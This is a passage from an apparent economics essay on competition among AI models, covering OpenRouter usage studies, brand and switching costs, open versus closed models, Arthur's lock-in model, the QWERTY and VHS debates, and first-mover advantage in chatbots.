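| Technology | 21.7% | 2.06 | × 8 | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.23 | × 9 | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 | × 6 | No decline |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.51 | × 5 | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.54 | × 1.7 | 37 weeks |

The coefficients have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so the one for trivia could be zero and the differences among the middle rows mean little. But the gap between programming and trivia is real. A coding agent fails if its model makes a serious mistake, while almost any recent model can answer a quiz question. OpenRouter's overall coefficient is high partly because half its traffic is programming. The same customers would appear less sensitive to capability if they did less programming.

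The coefficient for translation implies that old versions should lose share fairly quickly, but they don't lose any. Translation customers were still adopting new versions through most of the first year, which may hide a later decline.

Demirer and colleagues found the same contrast in what customers buy. In late 2025, tokens for programming came from models that scored 0.51 on average on their benchmark index, while tokens for translation came from models that averaged 0.32. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from models scoring about 0.6, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Most customers therefore chose a less capable model. That choice can still reflect the model's own traits, because a small model is cheaper to run and usually faster, and both advantages come largely from its weights. A single ranking by capability therefore leaves out much of what buyers want.

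The coefficient for the whole marketplace also fell over time, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, which cuts the effect of one unit from a factor of 24 to 13. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a real change, probably caused by coding agents coming to dominate traffic and concentrating on a few leading versions of similar capability. But the standard errors are 0.68 and 0.30, so chance could account for the whole difference.

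### How much of the inequality capability explains

A large coefficient does not establish that capability causes most of the differences in success, because the equation also includes a constant for each developer. That constant absorbs whatever raises or lowers demand for all of the developer's versions, such as its reputation, its customer support or how far people trust it with their data. The equation then estimates θ from differences among versions from the same developer. Because reputations can change, Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate constant for each developer in each quarter, and the coefficient rose only slightly, from 2.74 to 2.88.

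That stability means only that brand doesn't distort the estimate for capability. Brand could still have a large effect on use. If a famous name multiplied the use of every version that carried it by a hundred, the developer's constant would absorb that factor, and θ would be the same as if the name had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues don't publish the developer constants or how much of the variance the whole equation explains, so their results don't show how strong the effect of brand is. Their summary figures do allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance capability explains. A tenth of the weekly observations had a revenue share of 0.001 percent or less, and a tenth had 1.636 percent or more. The median, 0.040 percent, is almost exactly midway between these on a logarithmic scale, as it would be if ln(share) followed a bell curve. Those two points would then be 2.56 standard deviations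 apart, so the standard deviation of ln(share) is ln(1,636) ÷ 2.56, or 2.89, and the variance is about 8.3.

| Differences in capability that count | Standard deviation | Variance they produce | Share of 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differences between versions | 0.78 | 2.74² × 0.78² = 4.6 | 55% |
| Only those that developer, price and other controls don't predict | 0.45 | 2.74² × 0.45² = 1.5 | 18% |

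The 55 percent figure includes the part of success that could be due to either capability or another cause, such as a developer's reputation, and the 18 percent figure excludes it. The higher figure is more accurate if developers earned their reputations by making good models, and the lower one is more accurate if fame and money came first.

These are rough estimates. Rounding in the smallest revenue share alone could move the 55 percent to anywhere between 46 and 61. The coefficient describes shares of tokens while the spread describes shares of revenue, and using the spread of token counts would give about 43 and 14 percent instead. Both figures also leave out intrinsic traits that benchmarks don't measure. Still, they are evidence that capability matters considerably to which versions succeed in this marketplace, and that at least a third of the variation, probably more, comes from something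 other than measured capability.

### Why a one-line change takes weeks

Zhang and colleagues related each version's share to its share a week earlier. They estimated that about 88 percent of any gap between a version's current share and its eventual share remains after one week, which means half the gap closes in five and a half weeks.

Customers try a new version much sooner than they move their main workload to it. Across 277 applications, a new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and its share there peaked after about four weeks. Moving the main workload takes longer because the customer has to check the new version on its own tasks and adjust the software around it. This work is a switching cost, which is the time, money or stored data a user loses by changing models. Testing costs about the same for large and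 small customers, so a modest improvement is enough to justify switching for a company that processes billions of tokens, while a small customer may never bother.

A delay of this length weakens selection only a little, since most potential buyers still adopt a better version within a few months. The delay matters more for interpreting the evidence, because a study of the market a few weeks after a release will find buyers still using models they are about to leave.

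### Claude and Gemini in early 2025

Some buyers on OpenRouter stayed with a model that seemed worse value, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which followed daily use there from January to April 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including in the coding tools Cline and Roo Code. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and solved 60.4 percent of the problems in the Aider coding benchmark, compared with 72.9 percent for Gemini.

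Fradkin offers two kinds of explanation. Claude may have been better at real programming in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or had what programmers call better "vibes". Or customers may have stayed because of Anthropic's brand or because the coding tools worked more smoothly with Claude. If the companies had swapped weights but kept their names and tools, buyers would have switched to the company that now had Claude's weights under the first explanation, and stayed with Anthropic under the second.

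The example is weaker than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached OpenRouter only about two weeks before the data end, and at first only as a free trial version with strict usage limits. At the speed Zhang and colleagues estimate, buyers would have completed about a quarter of their eventual shift by then. The benchmark also compared Claude without its optional reasoning mode with a Gemini model that reasons before it answers. Reasoning uses extra tokens, so the saving per task was smaller than the difference in token prices. Buyers did shift toward Google later. In the longer record of Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50 percent in early 2025, and by mid-year Google had overtaken it with just over 40 percent, although much of Google's use went to its cheaper Flash models.

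Fradkin's other main finding, which is harder to explain away, is that use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was losing users to its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues add that the old version's loss nearly matched the new one's gain, and they saw the same pattern a few months later when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7. At least in the first weeks, Claude's customers mainly chose between versions of Claude. Rivals could still take most of a version's share over a full year, because their gains add up slowly, while a successor from the same developer takes its part almost immediately.

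Such loyalty could again have either cause, and the difference matters for evolution. Customers may stay because they like a coding habit or writing style that Anthropic passes on from one Claude to the next. They would then be selecting for an inherited trait, which is close to a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. If they stay because they know and trust the name, Anthropic could change the trait without losing any of them. Sales records look the same either way, but releases that conceal the developer's name can help distinguish the two causes.

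xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a clearer case of success through extrinsic factors. xAI released it in August 2025, and within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to partnerships with coding tools and subsidised prices; in Roo Code, for instance, the model was free. The use of other leading models continued on its earlier course, so the promotion seems mostly to have created new use. A model with different weights might have done as well on the same terms, provided that it could write acceptable code.

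### Cheap open models

The price gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be stronger evidence against capability and price as the main causes of demand. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open ones cost about 87 percent less than closed ones, after controlling for benchmark scores, age and some other features (a coefficient of about −2 on the logarithm of price). They again put the gap at about 90 percent in the 2026 version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Open models still stayed in the minority throughout 2025. The summary figure for their share of tokens is under 30 percent, but the share rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as xAI's closed models caught on.

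*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models on OpenRouter received 63 to 88 percent less use in July 2025 than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a graduate-level science test and a coding test, and cost $0.18 per million tokens compared with $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. The size of the gap depends on the method, and the gap is no longer statistically significant when the effect of benchmark scores is allowed to differ between open and closed models.

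This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' estimate that open versions get about 70 percent more use than closed ones after allowing for price and capability, though that estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. The results probably disagree because Zhang and colleagues included a constant for each developer. Most developers release only open or only closed models, so these constants absorb most of the disadvantage of being open. Nagle and Yue used no such constants, so the disadvantage shows up in their results.

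Their result therefore gives a rough idea of how large an advantage well-known closed developers can have. A shortfall of 63 to 88 percent means a closed model was used 2.7 to 8 times as much as a similar open one. To gain as much from capability alone, a version would need a lead of 0.36 to 0.77 units on the scale used by Zhang and colleagues, or four to nine months of progress at the frontier. The two studies measure capability differently, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It suggests that a closed developer's advantage is worth less than a year's lead in capability but much more than the gaps that usually separate the top few models.

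It is unclear whether that advantage is extrinsic, since it could come from trust in familiar companies or from hidden weaknesses in the open models. Nagle and Yue also mention switching costs and an aversion to foreign models, which could matter because several of the strongest open models come from China. They say they can't separate the possible causes.

Open models had a minority of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. In June 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that they had 69.1 percent of the tokens that went to models identifiable as open or closed. According to the news site NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, the seven models with the most tokens on OpenRouter are now all open, and the best open model scores 57 on a common benchmark index, against 61 for the best closed one.

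This reversal is consistent with buyers responding slowly but strongly to capability and price. It is less clear that they were responding to the models' weights. Open models are cheap largely because their licences let many companies run them and compete on price, and a licence is extrinsic to the model. Token counts also exaggerate the change. If open tokens still cost about an eighth as much as closed ones, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data from mid-2025, open models' 69 percent share of tokens would bring in only about a fifth of revenue.

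### Firms that use one model

If models were close substitutes and switching were easy, firms might spread their work among several, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin found this among applications on OpenRouter, where Cline, Roo Code and two popular chat applications each used several models. But each application serves many people, who may each have a favourite model, so we can learn little from its mixture about how any one user behaves.

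Demirer and colleagues examined individual firms' records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

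A firm may concentrate on one model out of habit, or because it tested several and found that one best for its work. Experiments with other models make the second explanation more plausible. But usage on Azure is weak evidence for either explanation, because nearly all the popular models Azure offered during those years came from OpenAI, which left firms few strong rivals to consider there.

### Buyers missing from the data

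Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only 0.3 to 1.1 percent of the market for access to models for use in software, depending on the method. That figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or another assistant through its own app. OpenRouter's records also omit large companies that negotiate contracts directly with developers and some popular coding tools, such as Cursor.

Buyers outside OpenRouter probably base their choices less on measured capability. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, since people who want to stay with one developer have little reason to pay a marketplace for access to others. A large company may have spent months approving a supplier and connecting it to its systems, so it will switch more slowly. Someone who uses the assistant that came with their phone may never compare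 models at all. The coefficient of 2.74 is therefore probably too high for the market as a whole, as is any estimate of S that relies on it.

Old versions may nevertheless disappear from consumer apps as quickly as they do from OpenRouter, because developers usually replace the default version on the day they release a new one. The developer then makes the choice for millions of people at once, so rapid turnover in such an app is evidence of what developers select for, but little evidence of what users would have picked.

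The bias could be in the opposite direction for traits that benchmarks don't measure. People who talk to an assistant every day may care more than programmers do about its warmth, humour or willingness to agree with them, and those qualities come largely from the model's weights. OpenRouter's records contain almost nothing about how strongly such traits affect demand. These traits are also closer than coding skill to the dispositions discussed in the predictions about AI evolution, such as selfishness and docility.

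## Increasing returns, network effects and lock-in

A better AI model may fail to win users if its rival becomes more attractive as more people use it. Economists call this increasing returns. When the effect is strong, a small early lead, possibly due to luck, can grow until almost nobody chooses the alternative. Some writers expect AI markets to work this way, and the standard economic model of the process specifies the conditions under which they would be right.

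### Arthur's model

The model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a better-known version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever gives them the higher payoff, and keep it. Some are A-fans, who would choose A if nobody else had bought anything, and the rest are B-fans. Every buyer also gains from earlier adopters of the same technology. For a B-fan, the payoffs are

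payoff from A = a + k × (earlier buyers of A)

payoff from B = b + k × (earlier buyers of B)

Here b is larger than a, because B-fans like B better, and k is what each earlier adopter adds. The B-fan will choose A anyway if A's payoff is higher, which happens when

A's lead over B > (b − a) ÷ k

The threshold is therefore the strength of the preference divided by the strength of the network effect. Suppose a B-fan values B at $9.80 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 50 cents to a product's value. The lead must exceed 19.6, so B-fans start buying A once it is 20 buyers ahead. If each earlier adopter adds $2, a lead of 5 is enough. A-fans likewise switch to B once its lead passes their own threshold.

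Until the lead reaches a threshold, everyone follows their own taste. A's lead rises by one whenever an A-fan arrives and falls by one whenever a B-fan does, so it moves up and down at random. Lock-in occurs once A's lead reaches the B-fans' threshold, because every later buyer then chooses A and the lead can only grow.

Mathematicians know the problem as the gambler's ruin, after a gambler who keeps betting until he either reaches a target or goes broke. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general formula. If both groups have the same threshold N, and p is the proportion of buyers who are A-fans, it reduces to

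chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^N)

With 55 percent A-fans, (1 − p) ÷ p is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.818. Its 20th power is 0.018, so A wins about 98 percent of the time. Its 5th power is 0.367, so A wins only about 73 percent of the time.

| Buyers who prefer A | A's chance with a threshold of 20 | A's chance with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 69% | 55% |
| 55% | 98% | 73% |
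| 60% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

Stronger network effects lower the threshold and make the outcome depend more on luck, because a short early run of B-fans is then enough to lock the market in to B. When 55 percent of buyers are A-fans, lock-in takes about 190 buyers on average with a threshold of 20, but only about 23 with a threshold of 5.

The strength of people's preferences matters, as well as how many people hold them. Suppose the two groups are equally large, but A-fans switch to B only when B leads by 15, while B-fans switch to A when A leads by 5. A then wins three times out of four.

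The result of the swap test depends on when A and B exchange all their traits. If they do so before the first sale, A's chance of winning falls from 98 to 2 percent with a threshold of 20, but only from 73 to 27 percent with a threshold of 5. If they do so after lock-in, buyers go on choosing A. S can therefore be high while a market is young and close to zero after lock-in. Arthur warns historians that people who see that one technology has won tend to look for reasons it was superior, although under increasing returns there may not be any.

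The model makes luck look more powerful than it would be in a market with hundreds of millions of users. If the threshold were a lead of 1,000 buyers, a technology that 51 percent of people preferred would be practically certain to win, because so many independent choices average out. Luck still matters at that scale if people don't choose independently. Suppose buyers arrive in groups of 1,000 and everyone in a group makes the same choice, as when a company picks one assistant for its whole staff. A threshold of 5,000 buyers is then a lead of only five groups, and a technology that 55 percent of the groups prefer again has a 73 percent chance of winning.

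Arthur also assumes that nobody owns either technology, that buyers never switch, and that the gain from each new adopter never runs out. If the gains level off, both technologies can survive.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The theory's most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, from the economic historian Paul David. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error because the metal bars that printed the letters kept jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other designs soon eliminated the jamming. Some also had a more sensible keyboard, where the ten letters in the middle row could spell more than 70 percent of English words.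 Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which people developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then locked the layout in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to a firm if the typists it could hire already knew the layout.
- Economies of scale: the whole system became cheaper as more typists and more machines shared one layout.
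- Quasi-irreversibility of investment: typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could cheaply change their keys, so the machines adapted to the typists.

David considered the dominance of the QWERTY keyboard a mistake. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

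In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis report finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They trace most of the claims for the Dvorak keyboard to Dvorak, who owned the patent and was the Navy's chief expert on time-and-motion studies when the Navy tested it. According to Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), which otherwise defends David and Arthur, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's layout only 2.3 to 6.2 percent ahead. A gain that small might not be worth retraining for.

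### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general argument in a 1995 article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small accidental ones. They distinguish three degrees of it, and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. This would be the case if the two formats were equally good and VHS won by chance.
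- Second-degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree: people knew, or could have known, of a better outcome that they could feasibly reach, and still missed it.

Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable inefficiency. In the other cases, nobody could have done better with what they knew, even if people now regret an old choice that would cost more to change than the change is worth.

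Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from B, although B becomes better once enough people use it. Arthur concludes that everyone will choose A. But if people know the payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If they don't, someone who owns B can pay early adopters to use it and recover the money later. With 100 expected adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450.

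This objection applies well to closed AI models, whose owners often subsidise use, as xAI did with its coding model. It is less convincing when one owner is much richer than another, because the owner of the better model may be unable to raise the money for a subsidy, even though it has more to gain from one.

The real history of video recorders also went against the theory. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, so it could hold more tape and record for longer at the same picture quality. RCA began selling VHS machines with four hours of recording time in 1977, and they overtook Betamax within months because buyers wanted the longer recording time, even though Betamax was the established format.

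Liebowitz and Margolis could win this debate without settling the question about evolution, because the debate is about waste and S is about causes. When chance decides between two equally good products, the result is first-degree path dependence, which is economically harmless, but S is about as low as it can be. For example, if people find two chatbots equally useful but one is more inclined to flatter, and one of them takes the whole market by luck, then luck also decides whether flattery becomes common or disappears.

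### Quality and network effects in software

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (*Does Quality Win?*, 2009) tested these ideas on 19 markets for personal-computer products, mostly software of the 1980s and 1990s, such as word processors, spreadsheets and web browsers. They measured a brand's quality by having two raters turn magazine reviews into scores from 2 to 10, and the size of its network by its accumulated market share over the previous three years.

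Tellis and colleagues found that market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average. They also found 34 cases in which one brand overtook another in market share. That brand had overtaken its rival in quality in the same year in 6 cases and in an earlier year in 17, and it had been better all along in 7. So they link 88 percent of the changes to quality. Microsoft's Excel, for example, passed Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993, despite Lotus's large network of users.

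Many of the matches behind the 88 percent figure could be coincidence, since a brand picked at random from a pair would be the better one about half the time. The statistical tests are more persuasive. A smaller brand's odds of taking the lead rose by 37 percent with each extra point of quality, while the relative size of the two networks had no significant effect. Past quality ratings also helped predict market share, but past market share didn't help predict ratings, which is evidence that reviewers weren't simply praising whatever was popular.

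Network effects did raise market share in other tests, and they appeared to strengthen the effect of quality. Tellis and colleagues suggest this may happen because some buyers judge quality for themselves and others copy coworkers who have often chosen well. Something similar could happen with AI if casual users follow programmers who test models carefully.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, points out that the sample contains only products that companies thought worth launching. Firms that expected network effects to defeat them may never have entered, so the sample is biased towards cases where quality could win. Computer makers also preinstalled some of the winning programs. Windows and its predecessor DOS dominated operating systems, the market where network effects were probably strongest, for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the alternatives. Gretz and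 Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis on American video games from 1995 to 2007. Quality and network effects both mattered again, but their strength varied over the life of each console generation.

Lock-in therefore seems possible but uncommon, and most likely where users depend heavily on one another or on software that other companies write. Whether AI is prone to lock-in depends on which of these conditions hold there.

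### What one AI user gains from another

The most familiar kind of network effect, in which a product such as the telephone becomes more useful as more people use it, is mostly missing from AI. A chatbot works about as well for its only user as it would for one of a billion. There are small exceptions, since colleagues share prompts and conversations, and a firm may find it easier to support one assistant than three.

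*The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts a winner-take-all market because of network effects. It describes an assistant that becomes more useful to a user, and harder to leave, as it collects information about them. This makes it hard for existing users to switch, but it doesn't attract new users, who have no history with any assistant, whereas lock-in in Arthur's model happens because new buyers join the leader.

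Many people also use several assistants at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users, who had used an average of 2.83 chat assistants. Only 17.6 percent had used just one. Such users count towards the totals of several products, which makes it harder for any one product to build a decisive lead. The survey is small, though, and may leave out people who use only the assistant that came with their phone. Some respondents may also have tried several assistants to find a single favourite. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude.

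### Tools and integrations

Complementary products are a more plausible source of lock-in. Windows was attractive partly because so many programs ran on it, and an AI model is more useful when it connects to a company's files, calendars and databases. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a company that has built a model into its product may have to retrain and retest components, rebuild engineering workflows and teach its staff new tools in order to change providers. Some software also depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a provider's model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Another provider's model can't use them, so a company that switches has to process its documents again.

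Common standards reduce these switching costs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a developer write a connection to an outside tool once and use it with many models. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says MCP lowers switching costs, but adds that each provider still has its own methods for logging in and choosing models. Providers also store customers' data in formats that are awkward to export. The paper concludes that switching can become harder even as the price of tokens falls.

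One easily measured cost of switching providers is the loss of a discount on repeated text. When a customer sends the same long text repeatedly, the provider keeps a processed copy, called a cache, and charges much less for using it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent identical histories to a DeepSeek service that had already cached them and to a Qwen service that had not. The Qwen request cost about 13 times as much as the DeepSeek request with a history of 10,000 tokens, and about 26 times as much with 200,000 tokens. But Qwen was still 44 percent cheaper than DeepSeek would have been without a cache, and it caches the history too, so the penalty falls mostly on the first request. That might keep a customer from changing models in the middle of a task, but it would hardly keep them from using another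 model for the next task.

Integration costs are harder to measure because they are difficult to separate from quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the high prices customers pay for closed models as evidence that they value reliability and integration and want to avoid switching costs. It cites an estimate that using more open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Hidden weaknesses in open models could also explain why customers pass up these savings. The paper concludes that switching costs delay switching but don't prevent it when the difference in price and performance is large. This fits the gradual but substantial shifts on OpenRouter.

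### Data from users

The effect closest to Arthur's idea is learning by using, in which a technology improves because people adopt it. People in AI call this the data flywheel. Use produces data that improve the product, and the improvement attracts more use.

Companies that build on a model also learn from using it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a market with an established developer, a company that builds an application on its model, and a new developer whose model arrives later. By running the application, the company learns how to test, instruct and adapt the model. Some of that knowledge would help with any model, but some works only within the same model family and makes it easier to stay with that family. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how large this advantage is in practice.

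User data can also improve the weights of later versions. *Echo* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on users' corrections, predicts a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat". A widely used agent would encounter rare problems that don't appear in public text, learn to solve them, and so attract more professional users. Recent evidence gives this prediction limited support, since the leader on OpenRouter has changed and the best open models have come close to the best closed ones. However, Google has plenty of user data from its other products, and a rival can obtain some of a leader's advantage by distillation.

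If the flywheel works, it blurs the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic causes. Suppose a developer gets an early lead by luck, collects more data as a result, and uses it to train better models over several generations. The later models succeed because of their own weights, and would pass the swap test, but those weights are better because of the early luck.

### Habits and stored memory

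Chatbot users have less to learn than QWERTY typists did, because they write in ordinary language and the same question works in any assistant. The knowledge that would be hard to replace if they switched is often the product's stored record of them.

*The Memory Wars* compares losing that record to a "cognitive amputation". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues more soberly that people who change assistants have to explain their preferences again, and that the loss is also emotional if they have confided in the old assistant about their relationships or how they cope with stress. The paper proposes that such memories will concentrate the market among leading firms, but less so if people have a right to take their data with them and companies use compatible formats. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how many people stay with an assistant because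 of what it has stored.

Companies have made these memories easier to move. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta can import chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant has stored. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) calls the switch simple for people who know where to look. In November, *ICYMI* (Google, 2026) advertised a way to bring chat history and memory summaries into Gemini.

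A company has good reason to offer imports, which help it take its rivals' customers, but less reason to make leaving easy. A summary also probably loses some of what the old assistant had stored. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people often stay with a service because moving data and changing settings is a hassle, and that AI agents can do this work for them. If they do, lock-in that consists only of such work would disappear. Someone attached to a particular assistant's manner would still be reluctant to leave, but that attachment is partly to the model's own traits.

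### Where the conditions hold

The table gives a rough judgment of how strong each condition is in three parts of the market.

| Condition | Chat products | Developer interfaces | Open-weight families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from other users | Weak | Weak | Moderate, through shared tools and derivatives |
| Tools and integrations | Moderate | Weak for simple requests, strong for complex systems | Moderate |
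| Data that improve later models | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured | Weak, because other companies run many of the copies |
| Learned habits | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Stored memory and data | Moderate, and weaker as exports improve | Moderate where the provider stores the data | Weak, because customers can store their own |

Chat products have switching costs but little of the feedback that drives Arthur's model. Memory can discourage existing users from switching, but someone new to AI gains almost nothing from an assistant's popularity. A new company with a better product can therefore win new users, and can win over its rivals' users if it can import their history. If one chatbot stays far ahead for years, fame, default placement or people copying one another probably explain its lead more than network effects do.

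How hard it is for developers to switch models depends on the complexity of their software. A developer whose program sends a paragraph for translation can change models in minutes, especially since many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. A developer with a large system of agents, stored data and carefully tuned instructions is closer to David's QWERTY typists, because switching would waste much of the investment. Even so, most of these customers eventually switch if another model is sufficiently better or cheaper.

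Open-weight families come closest to Arthur's assumption that nobody controls the technology. A popular family attracts more hosts, tools and fine-tuned derivatives, which make it more useful to the next adopter. Companies also learn how to adapt it and can reuse some of that knowledge with the next version. But customers can keep running the old weights, move to another host, or use a different family for a new project. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued publicly that open weights help customers avoid lock-in, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, though many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the matter. Open models can also limit lock-in without being adopted. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who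 never moved to it.

### Returns that go to the developer

Most of these advantages belong to a developer's whole line of models. Memories and connected tools stay with the product when the version changes, and a developer can train each new model on data from users of earlier ones. Only a few investments, such as prompts tuned to one version, favour that version over its successor.

A technology in Arthur's sense can change over time and exist in many variants. In 1904 there were several dozen kinds of steam car, and buyers who chose steam over petrol still had to choose among them. Claude, GPT and Gemini are technologies in this sense, and their versions are the variants. Steam-car buyers picked their own variant and kept it, but a chatbot's developer usually picks the default version and can change it overnight.

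Lock-in to a developer therefore gives the developer more influence over which versions spread, and the market less. If saved memories and integrations keep people from leaving, a company can replace a blunt model with a flattering one, or a cautious model with a reckless one, and keep most of its users for a while. The new version's traits will then spread because the developer chose them, even if many users preferred the old ones.

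## Being first and being well known

A company that enters a market early can keep an advantage even if its customers gain nothing from one another. People may remember its name, get used to its product, or never look for another. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, define first-mover advantage as the benefit a firm enjoys because it entered a new market early. The benefit can be profit, market share or survival. Besides switching costs and network effects, they trace it to two sources:

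- Technology: the pioneer learns to make the product before its rivals do, and protects the method with patents or secrecy.
- Scarce assets: the pioneer takes the best of something limited, such as good locations or a place in customers' minds.

Without network effects, a pioneer's head start usually shrinks, because rivals learn the technology and customers eventually compare products.

For chatbots, which have weak network effects, a place in customers' minds is probably the most important of these assets. It can matter even when the products are equal. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, where the earliest chains kept an advantage although the stores were essentially alike, so the advantage was entirely extrinsic. In most markets the effect of entering early is harder to isolate, because a skilled company may be able both to enter early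 and to make a better product. Some of the success that seems to come from its timing is then due to its skill.

### How often pioneers failed

By the early 1990s most research seemed to show that pioneers did very well, with average market shares of about 30 percent. Much of it used a database called PIMS, in which companies reported whether they had been pioneers. The database left out companies that had already failed, and 52 percent of those in it called themselves pioneers.

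In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) avoided both problems by reading books and magazines published while each market was young. For each of 36 product categories, they identified the pioneer (the first firm to sell the product) and the early leader (the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly).

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
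| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | More than half |

Studying only the surviving pioneers would nearly double the apparent reward for being first. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed, and the 19 survivors had an average market share of 19 percent. Counting each failure as zero lowers the average to 10 percent (19 × 19 ÷ 36).

People also tend to remember the winner as the pioneer. A company called MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, though many people think Apple did. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer, was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, so the earlier studies may have credited pioneers with the success of companies that came later.

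The figures for early leaders are biased too, because a company counts as one only if it has already succeeded. The results also depend on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

ChatGPT is closer to an early leader than to a pioneer. Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and few people now remember it. So the 47 percent failure rate for pioneers is a poor guide to ChatGPT's prospects.

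*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. In the 12 categories with data on what customers valued, pioneers did worse where customers cared more about quality and better where they cared more about variety. These findings are a reason to expect early chatbots to be vulnerable, because AI models improve quickly and most users care about quality. But OpenAI can adopt new technology too. It has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times while keeping the name, the app and the users' accounts.

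### ChatGPT's share since 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Perplexity followed a month later, and Claude and Google's Bard, which became Gemini, followed in March 2023, according to *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a report by the marketing agency Graphite. Four months is a short head start over main rivals. For innovations introduced from 1967 to 1986, Lieberman and Montgomery cite an average of 3.4 years before the first competitor appeared. They also cite evidence that a longer gap gives the pioneer a larger market share.

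Graphite says ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer app in history after only two of those months. Being first in the app stores seems to have mattered much less. Perplexity's iPhone and Android apps came out about two months before ChatGPT's, but Perplexity has stayed far behind.

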